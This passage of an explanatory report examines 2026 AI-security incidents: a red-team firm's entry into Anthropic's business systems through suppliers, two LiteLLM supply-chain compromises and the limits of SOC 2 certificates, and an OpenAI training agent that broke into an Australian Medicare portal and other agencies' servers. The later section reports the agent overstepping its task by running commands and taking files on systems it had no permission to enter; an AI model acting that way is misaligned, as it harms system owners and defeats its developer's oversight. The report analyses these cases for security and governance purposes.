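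Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of these systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Washington Post, gives the company's version in more detail. The systems contained business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Cathedral did not reach model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with the models. It had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the suppliers' products. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

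The two companies disagree about what the test means. Cathedral says there is a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most sensitive technology, and that other companies should take this as a warning. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, so it benefits from alarming results, while Anthropic has an interest in playing them down.

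On the facts both sides accept, the intrusion does not show that ASL-3 failed. The standard protects weights, and Anthropic stated in 2025 that protecting them was only one part of its security programme. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring, but a start-up trying for a few days is a weak test compared with what a state could do.

However, business systems and weights are less separate than that suggests. Internal messages about advanced models could help a thief work out which employees have access to the weights and how to deceive them. Anthropic had included attacks through suppliers and the exploitation of outside services in its threat model for ASL-3, and regular reviews of suppliers' security were already part of the ASL-2 baseline. In version 3.4, it lists central control of other companies' applications among the precautions that developers will probably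 need against opportunistic theft of weights.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft at The Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks at any company, but he thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

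The ASL-3 standard does little for a customer worried about this kind of intrusion. If the home insurer builds its claims assistant on Claude, ASL-3 makes it less likely that criminals will obtain the underlying model, but it gives no assurance that the claims director's contact details are safe in Anthropic's sales software. To judge that risk, the insurer would need to ask which suppliers can reach its data, how Anthropic checks them, and how soon Anthropic would tell customers about a breach.

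## Two compromises of LiteLLM and the certificates around them

Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems through software that Anthropic buys from other companies. In a supply-chain attack, criminals exploit the same kind of dependence on a larger scale by compromising one component or supplier to reach everyone who uses it. Attackers did this twice in 2026 with LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models. Its maker advertised security certificates before the first attack and had a new auditor's report before the second.

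### What LiteLLM does and why customers ask for a report

LiteLLM passes each request from an application to one of more than 100 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An organisation using it can change models without rewriting its applications, and can log requests and cap spending in one place. But LiteLLM needs an access key for every model provider it uses. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), a German news report, describes these as the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI systems. Anyone who steals them can run models at the owner's expense.

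Suppose the home insurer wants to put LiteLLM between its claims assistant and two model suppliers. LiteLLM is open source, so the insurer's engineers can read the code, but they can't see who can publish a new version or how quickly the maker's staff cancel a lost key. The insurer's approval process therefore requests a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, in which an outsider vouches for the supplier's security controls or for the management system behind them. One examination can serve hundreds of customers, who would otherwise each send a questionnaire. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, many companies seek a SOC 2 report because their contracts with business partners require one.

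An independent accountant conducts a SOC (System and Organization Controls) examination under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination can cover security, availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy, but a supplier may have only its security examined.

A Type 1 report covers a single date, and a Type 2 report covers a period. If a company requires managers to remove a departing employee's access within one day, the auditor for a Type 1 report checks whether that rule was in place on, say, 30 June and whether it would achieve its purpose. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether staff followed the rule, perhaps by picking 15 people who left during the year and looking up when each lost access. The period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to the accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Type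 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. Type 2 is the stronger evidence, and the firm advises readers of a Type 1 report to ask why the supplier chose it.

Even a favourable Type 2 report has many limits. The report on Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, covers only security, for the year to 31 May 2026. The auditor, Schellman, concluded that the company's controls were well designed and had worked. But Schellman examined the forums that Discourse hosts for customers, so an organisation that runs the software on its own servers is not among the report's intended readers. Schellman did not test the data centres and cloud services that Discourse relies on. It also warned that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that controls that worked during the year may stop working when conditions change.

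### The March compromise

The first attack on LiteLLM came through a security tool. LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions, used a free scanner called Trivy to look for known weaknesses. On 19 March, an attacker used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, according to its maintainer, Aqua Security. LiteLLM's explanation, as reported by TechInformed, is that the damage was worse because the pipeline was not set to use a particular version of Trivy that someone had already checked. The pipeline also shared one environment between tasks, so the scanner ran close to the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which were stored there as fixed values.

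LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* dates the first malicious release to 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The release appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software, and a second malicious version followed soon after. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys from any computer that ran it, then sent them to the attacker. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

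The exposure was short partly by luck. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the firm FutureSearch, found the malware because a bug in it caused a crash. Better-written malware might have stayed up for much longer.

Forty minutes is also a long time for such popular software. TechInformed cites nearly 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day at the end of March, or about 97,000 every 40 minutes. The figure is only a rough guide to the scale, because many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions, and automated systems account for many downloads of this kind.

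In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds a figure of 434,000 software pipelines. "Exposed" means that the attacker could have taken the credentials, and many of these organisations may never have suffered an intrusion.

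Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The company, valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had harmed it.

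An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claims to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code, video interviews and copies of passports. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about that claim. Hartman relays a report that the intruders entered with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. That would fit malware that harvests credentials, but the exact path from LiteLLM to Mercor's files is not publicly established. If the gang's claim is true, a flaw in how a software company ran its scanner led to the theft of identity documents from people who had recorded interviews for a recruiter.

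### Delve's part in the certificates

When the malicious versions appeared, LiteLLM's website listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* reports that the badges were still there on 25 March. It also reports that Delve had handled the certification work, as does Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. Delve sells software that gathers a client's evidence for its auditors. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million.

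A former client writing as DeepDelver had already accused Delve, in a piece also titled *Delve*, of hosting public web pages that listed security measures its clients had never implemented. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes further accusations, including that audit conclusions were written before the observation period had ended and that controls were marked as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If true, the early conclusions would defeat the purpose of a Type 2 report, which is to assess whether controls worked throughout the observation period.

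Delve denies this. It says it does not issue reports, independent licensed auditors reach the final opinions, and clients may bring their own auditor. It describes the allegedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They also say the posts combine fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

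By then the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory of companies, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Delve offered clients free new audits and security tests. According to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Delve also said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network, and its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. That was not an admission of fraud. The dispute was unresolved when The Tech reported on it on 9 April.

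Delve's main defence is that someone else signed the SOC 2 reports. This is how SOC 2 works, since only an accounting firm can give the opinion. But it is a weaker reason for customers to trust the result, because Delve also offered clients auditors from its own network. An auditor who depends on Delve for future clients has a reason to be lenient with current ones. KPMG notes growing ethical concerns about audit firms with business ties to the sellers of SOC 2 tools, and names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence.

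Accountants had worried about the wider market too. The Journal of Accountancy's article, which does not mention Delve, describes dozens of tool sellers that promise quick results, some within hours. In the article, Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says you can compare five of the resulting reports and find them identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman gains if customers distrust its cheaper competitors, but anyone with two of the reports can check the claim. The article also says the tools can improve honest audits, for instance by drawing evidence directly from a client's systems instead of relying on screenshots.

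If the accusations about Delve's practices are accurate, a customer would have good reason to disregard LiteLLM's report. But none of this establishes that the report was false, and a company with a worthless certificate may still have decent security.

### A new report from an independent auditor

LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced on 30 March in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both certifications again, using Vanta, another compliance software company, and would find independent auditors. The company had also rebuilt its release pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments, stronger checks and better separation of releases. Google's security firm Mandiant compared earlier releases with the source code and found no other compromised versions.

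The new SOC 2 Type 2 report was ready by 8 September. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that an independent auditor validated it, but does not name the auditor. The notice also says that the report completes the recertification announced in March, but that plan included ISO 27001, which the notice does not mention. A later version of the company's security questionnaire also lists only SOC 2 in its answer about audits. Customers who need the ISO certificate should ask LiteLLM about it.

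They should also check the dates in the report. Just over five months passed between the March announcement and 8 September, and a Type 2 period usually lasts at least six months. So either the auditor examined an unusually short period, or the period began before the announcement and may include the March compromise. Both are legitimate, but a report on April to July would cover the new pipeline, while one on a period that began in January would partly cover the pipeline that failed.

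### The October compromise

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's detailed account of the second attack, traces it to 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, replaced the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Anyone with a copy of the original file could still use it.

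The internal tool was an experiment in having agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub, so it needed a GitHub access token. Proposing changes requires very little authority, and LiteLLM could have given the agent a separate account with narrow permissions. Instead, the tool held a token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation.

On 10 October, 136 days after the exposure, an attacker used the master key to enter the tool and take the token, which gave owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code repositories. GitHub issues such tokens after a user has passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker did not have to pass that check, even for sensitive changes. The attacker then used the company's automated build system to run code that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers with permission to maintain the software.

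The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. The first attempt, proposed as an ordinary change, failed because LiteLLM strictly limited who could approve changes to that system. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change without approval.

Publishing a version normally required an authorised engineer to start the release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it temporarily wanted to release fixes more often. The attacker used a different stolen identity for each step.

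A rule that requires two people protects against one dishonest or careless employee only if a different person uses each identity. Here one attacker had both tokens. The records would show one engineer starting the release and a colleague approving it, so an auditor who checked only for two names would have passed it. A physical device is harder to steal remotely, so requiring one for approval would have given the company better evidence that a second person had approved the release.

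LiteLLM notes that, with the owner's token, the attacker could have relaxed or removed the release rule anyway. The company thinks the attacker used two engineers' identities instead because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in the logs. That is plausible, but the attacker had already left such entries by switching off the restrictions on the release system, and the company noticed the attack only after the malicious version was public, so another warning in the same logs might not have helped. Relaxing the rule made the attack easier to hide, but the unrevoked key and the token's excessive authority did more to make it possible.

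In its first report, published on the day of the attack, LiteLLM emphasised that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The company has since warned that parts of that report were inaccurate or incomplete. According to the later account, the controls were less independent than the first report implied, because one token could disable the approval restrictions, gave access to the other tokens and could have changed the release rule.

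The main times on 21 October, in UTC, were as follows.

| Time | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| About 11:40 | The pipeline publishes malicious version 1.107.0 | – |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it | About 80 minutes |
| 13:23 | Staff freeze the release on PyPI | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 14:20 | Staff finish removing the container images | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

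The container images, which are packaged copies of the software that run with little setup, took nearly an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the place where it published them. KIberblick reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images during this time, so a customer whose servers automatically fetched the stable version could have received the malware. The company's own pipeline had built and signed the release, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which leaves one fewer key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could presumably still sign whatever it builds.

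The security company Wiz estimates that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this version, and LiteLLM says customers using its private enterprise release were unaffected.

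Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified. Researchers linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men they allege are members.

### What a reviewer could have known

If the insurer's reviewer had considered LiteLLM in mid-March, they would have seen two respected certifications on its website. The accusations against Delve had probably not reached most customers by then, since Delve first responded to them on 20 March. The reviewer could still have asked for the full SOC 2 report and seen who had signed it. The Journal of Accountancy's article suggests checking the audit firm's size, qualifications and peer review results, and whether the tests suit the system. These checks take an afternoon and might have revealed a weak report.

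They would not have revealed the danger from Trivy, which began on 19 March. At best, an engineer who asked how LiteLLM published its software might have learned that the pipeline automatically accepted new versions of its scanner.

An early 2025 version of LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* would also have been informative. It listed two employees and a security team of two. It stated that the company had no incident management programme because customers ran the software themselves and were responsible for incidents. The staff numbers may have been out of date by 2026, but the division of responsibility would have mattered to an insurer planning to run LiteLLM on its own servers, because its own engineers would have to notice and respond if the gateway leaked keys overnight.

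By June, a reviewer had much more information about LiteLLM, most of it unfavourable. LiteLLM had explained how the first attack happened and rebuilt its pipeline. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes an outside audit of the gateway by Veria Labs, a new bug bounty programme, and fixes for several serious vulnerabilities. Attackers had also exploited a separate flaw soon after it became public, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. The new SOC 2 report was probably still in preparation.

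In June, a reviewer could reasonably have approved LiteLLM with conditions or rejected it. The master key had already been exposed by then and still worked. Customers had no obvious way to learn this from the company's security notices, but they could have asked for a list of every credential LiteLLM had exposed since March, with the date staff confirmed that each no longer worked. To answer honestly, someone at LiteLLM would have had to check whether the credentials still worked.

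On 20 October, LiteLLM looked better than at either earlier date. It had the new Type 2 report, and Dholakia and Jaffer had announced a director of security and 79 security fixes in a month in *August Townhall Updates*. A few weeks earlier, the company could truthfully have told the reviewer that its release approval account was locked to a device in its office. But the attacker had held the owner's token for ten days, and LiteLLM relaxed the release rule that same week. The insurer could have had good reasons to approve LiteLLM on Tuesday and still have installed the malware the next day.

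Reviewers can't prevent this by reading more carefully, but the insurer can limit the damage from a bad release. PyPI carried the malicious versions for about 40 minutes in March and under two hours in October, so a customer that waited 24 hours before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks. Waiting also delays repairs. Attackers took no more than 36 hours to exploit the separate flaw that SC Media describes, and a customer with a one-week delay could still have been without the repair. A one-day wait, which a security engineer may waive for an urgent fix, seems reasonable. The insurer could also give LiteLLM keys with low spending limits, so that a thief could not spend much before somebody noticed.

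### A false certificate, a narrow one or a later failure

There are three possible explanations for how a certified company could have suffered such an attack. The certificate may have been false. It may have been accurate but not have covered what the attacker used. Or the controls may have worked during the audit and failed afterwards.

If the accusations against Delve apply to LiteLLM's earlier report, the insurer would have approved the gateway based on tests that nobody performed. That would be a serious wrong to customers, but it would explain little about how the attacker got in. An honest auditor might have objected to fixed publishing credentials in a shared environment, but might also have accepted them, because the supplier itself states which controls it uses to meet the SOC 2 criteria. The October compromise is also hard to blame on the earlier report, because LiteLLM had replaced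 its certificate by then, with what it describes as independent validation, and an attacker still published malware under its name.

Limited scope fits the March attack better. The malicious versions reached customers who downloaded LiteLLM from PyPI, while the company's hosted service and official container image were unaffected. A report on the hosted service, like the one on Discourse, could have been entirely correct and still been of no use to a customer who downloaded the package. A 2025 copy of LiteLLM's documentation says that the company stores no data from customers who run the software themselves, so an auditor concerned with how LiteLLM protected customers' data would have had little reason to consider them. Those customers needed to know whether somebody else could publish software in LiteLLM's name.

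The customer has to check whether the report's description of the system includes the release pipeline. If it doesn't, the insurer should treat the report as evidence about a different service. The agent tool behind the October attack is harder to deal with. A company could easily leave an internal experiment out of a system description, but this one held a token that controlled everything LiteLLM published. An auditor would have found it by starting with the most powerful credentials and asking where each one was stored, but might have missed it by starting with a list of products.

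LiteLLM relaxed the release rule within days of the attack, a clear case of later change that no report available to customers at the time could have covered. Choosing faster repairs over stronger approval was a risk acceptance, whether or not anyone called it one. Urgent fixes can justify such a choice, but a temporary exception should have an end date and a named owner, and should preferably keep the part of the rule that an intruder can't copy. For example, LiteLLM could have let more engineers start releases while still requiring the device in the office for approval.

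The unrevoked key is different, because that failure began on 27 May, when the new audit may have been in progress. Even an auditor testing the right control could have missed it. Suppose LiteLLM had marked 40 keys for revocation during the audit period, one of them was still active, and the auditor checked ten at random. The auditor would have had a one in four chance of finding the active key. An auditor who found it would have reported an exception, and LiteLLM would probably have revoked the key months before anyone used it.

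Of the three explanations, an ordinary failure to finish a task accounts for most of what happened in October. Staff had recognised the danger and decided what to do about the exposed keys, but they did not complete the technical work. A task to revoke a key should stay open until somebody has tried the old key and seen the system refuse it. Engineers have to run that test, but a governance committee or an auditor can ask to see the result.

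### Measuring the effect of certification on breaches

Two attacks on one company can't show whether certification makes breaches less likely. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could mislead too. Customers press hardest for certificates from suppliers that hold something valuable, and attackers prefer the same suppliers. Certified companies may also discover more of their breaches, because auditors expect them to keep logs and have a procedure for incidents.

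Differences in detection alone could make certification look harmful even if certified companies are breached less often. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 certified companies and 60 of 1,000 uncertified ones are breached in a year. If the certified companies detect 80% of their breaches and the others only half, 40 certified companies will report a breach, against 30 uncertified ones.

A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that had not yet certified. It would count breaches that outsiders can observe, such as malicious releases or stolen data offered for sale, so that better detection did not distort the result. It would also record the type of report, what it covered and who signed it. If it recorded only whether a company claimed SOC 2, it would put LiteLLM in the same category in March and October, despite the change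 of auditor and the rebuilt pipeline.

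## How an OpenAI agent's breach in Australia was detected and reported

LiteLLM published its first report on the October attack the same day and later had to correct it. A few months earlier, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into an Australian government website. OpenAI investigated before telling the agency concerned, almost three months after the break-in. There was no outside attacker, so OpenAI had to report what its own system had done.

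### What the agent was looking for

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of what happened. In June 2026, the company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that did not have all the safeguards in its public products. Staff give such models research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and analyse public information. They asked this one how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

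The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, read internal files and source code, retrieved statistics and wrote files. The statistics were totals, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

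OpenAI's review found activity at four public bodies, and the Medicare case was the most serious. A model obtained configuration details and operational logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Agents also retrieved settings and survey totals from Victoria's health department, although OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. The material they took from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public.

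The breach was a safety failure for OpenAI, in Lin and colleagues' sense, but an ordinary security incident for Services Australia, which had to find out what the intruder had accessed and close the way in.

### Where the 97 days went

The table gives Australian dates.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
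| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

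Most of these dates are well supported. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also gives 10, 15 and 24 September. The contact on 22 September is less certain because it comes from a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Albanese dated the access to 18 June, which gives the commonly cited delay of 84 days before the email. That count is a day too long because it starts from a San Francisco date and ends on a Canberra one. The access happened on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, when it was already 19 June in Canberra. The email reached Canberra on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. The delay is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same time zone.

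Detection took the longest, at up to 54 days. OpenAI began reviewing old activity only after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and understandably took weeks. A company that runs agents on that scale needs an alarm that goes off during the run and can't rely on searching the records afterwards.

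Services Australia's own defences didn't catch the intrusion either. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both organisations took to detect it. Detection is security work at both organisations, but OpenAI also had a governance task. Someone with authority over the research should have insisted on live alarms before staff connected a model with reduced safeguards to the internet.

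OpenAI then took 29 days to notify Services Australia. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company already knew enough for a first notice. It still had to make the governance decisions about whom to tell, how much to say and when. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response.

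In August, OpenAI's global affairs team publicly asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to the Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). By then, OpenAI's security team had a record of such an incident, but Services Australia would not receive an email about it for more than two weeks. The policy staff could have pressed for a notice if they knew about the Medicare breach. If they didn't know, a handover had failed inside OpenAI before the one in Canberra did.

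In early September, OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended AI behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That is a fair point about odd behaviour that stays inside a laboratory, but a poor excuse here, because a company that learns it has been inside someone else's server should know to tell the owner even without a new standard.

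The last 14 days of the delay were on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an address for public reports of security weaknesses, which staff checked once a day. They found the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began validating it on Monday. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, but the email had not gone there.

The email's address and its subject, a "security vulnerability", made it look to staff like a tip-off. Organisations usually respond to a tip-off by checking whether the weakness exists. The agency did this competently and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday with help from its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems. But the email also said that an AI model had already used the weakness to read internal files, and a report of an actual intrusion should go to the incident team the same day.

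The signals agency was told promptly, on the day of confirmation, but the governance handovers were slower. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The institute was presumably best placed to see why an agent breaking into a government server matters even when it takes only statistics. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but if the Guardian's date is right, the agency didn't ask for details for 12 days. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

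Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called its manner of notification unacceptable. The criticism is fair, since 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. His tone softened within a week, and after OpenAI apologized he described the company as constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

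### Which reporting duties applied

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day deadline is longer than the 24 hours that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows for warning of severe security incidents.

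The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet the definition, which has four categories, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Two require death or bodily injury, resulting from either unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, and nobody was hurt in Australia. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent ignored the limits of its task, but OpenAI has not described it as deceiving anyone.

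California officials took a similar view of a related case, the Hugging Face hack, which they said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That decision doesn't settle the Medicare case, but it would be strange if breaking into a statistics portal met the threshold when hacking a technology company did not.

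Even if the law had applied, it would have been of limited help to Australia. OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, fifteen days after 12 August and two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to an office in California, and the law does not require notice to the organisation whose system the agent entered.

A company can be sued over an incident it had no duty to report. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

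Australian law probably didn't oblige OpenAI to notify anyone either. Its main breach-notification duties fall on the organisation breached. The Privacy Act requires an organisation that holds personal information to tell the regulator and the people affected when unauthorised access is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia held the data, and there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires many businesses to report ransomware payments, but nobody demanded a ransom.

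The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* page says that existing frameworks, including its crisis management framework, will continue to guide its response to major AI incidents. The crisis framework organises what officials do once they know about an incident, so it depends on someone telling them. After the breach, Albanese ordered an urgent review that would consider new legislation and whether anyone had committed an offence. The question of an offence is difficult because computer crimes usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says it didn't intend the access.

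All these rules set their reporting thresholds by the damage done. That makes sense for most accidents, since it spares regulators reports of trivial ones. It works badly for agents, because the same behaviour can cause very different damage depending on which server the agent reaches. If the agent had found patient records behind the same weakness, OpenAI's mistake would have been identical but the harm far greater. A better trigger would be an agent gaining non-public access to a system its developer has no permission to enter, whatever it finds there.

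Some of the pressure for change comes from OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 before it passed. Its request in August was about monitoring and security. But at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would also support mandatory reporting of breaches (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

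### Whether to wait for the full facts

OpenAI had some good reasons to investigate before telling anyone. Its review found four public bodies whose cases turned out very differently. A hurried warning to the Institute of Health and Welfare might have set off an emergency response over statistics that anyone could download. Too many early notices would also burden the agencies receiving them. One that checks its inbox once a day would struggle with 40 vague warnings from several AI companies, and its staff might learn to ignore them. A company's lawyers will also usually prefer to say nothing until they know what the company would be admitting.

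But OpenAI couldn't complete the investigation alone. It says that whether its agents should have had access to the Victorian data depends on the health department's policies, so only the department could answer that. Services Australia had server logs that could show what the agent did there and whether anyone else had used the same weakness. Organisations often delete logs after a fixed period, so each week of delay in notifying them can mean losing evidence that the investigators need.

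Waiting also left the weakness open. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that was unknown to the people who could close it. If an agent found it while looking up spending on skin medicines, a criminal looking for a way in could have found it too. Researchers often delay publishing a weakness until the owner has repaired it, but the owner still needs to know at once.

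The extra time didn't produce an accurate notice. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. The company may have used the word in two senses, or may have learned more in between. Either way, the difference matters to a security team, which has to replace stolen passwords and keys quickly. Services Australia would have been better off if OpenAI had notified it in August and said that it had not yet checked for credentials.

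OpenAI could have resolved most of this by sending two notices. It would send the first as soon as staff had good evidence that an agent had got into a non-public part of someone else's system. This notice could fit on one page and would give the time of access, the system affected, what the agent was known to have done, what remained unchecked, a contact and the date of the next update. The second notice would be the full account, sent when it was ready. Under this rule, OpenAI would have notified Services Australia within a day or so of the August findings. The Institute of Health and Welfare could have waited for the full account, since the attempts to get past its controls had failed.

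Kwon accepted the principle at the hearing, saying OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and to update them regularly. It is also reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, which will be an early test of the promise. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This suggests that at least one competitor doesn't consider fast notice impractical, although it is easy to say so about a rival's incident.

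### What an approval to run the agent would have had to specify

Many approval processes focus on a model's release, but OpenAI never meant to release this one. Approval would have had to come before training, when staff first connected the model to live websites.

OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer research questions using published statistics. A committee could have approved that purpose without asking what would restrict the agent to it. A list of permitted websites would not have prevented the breach, because it would have included the Medicare statistics service, which publishes the kind of figures the agent was looking for. The approval had to cover what the agent could do on a site as well as which sites it could visit. It could have allowed the agent to read public pages and download published reports, but not to run commands on an outside server, write files there or use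 any credential it found. Engineers could then have enforced those limits outside the model, so that they didn't depend on its judgement.

A stricter option is to train the model on a saved copy of public websites, where a break-in would affect nobody. This makes training less realistic, since live sites change and sometimes fail, and a model trained without them may be less useful. OpenAI evidently accepts some loss of realism. Since the breach, it has added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access.

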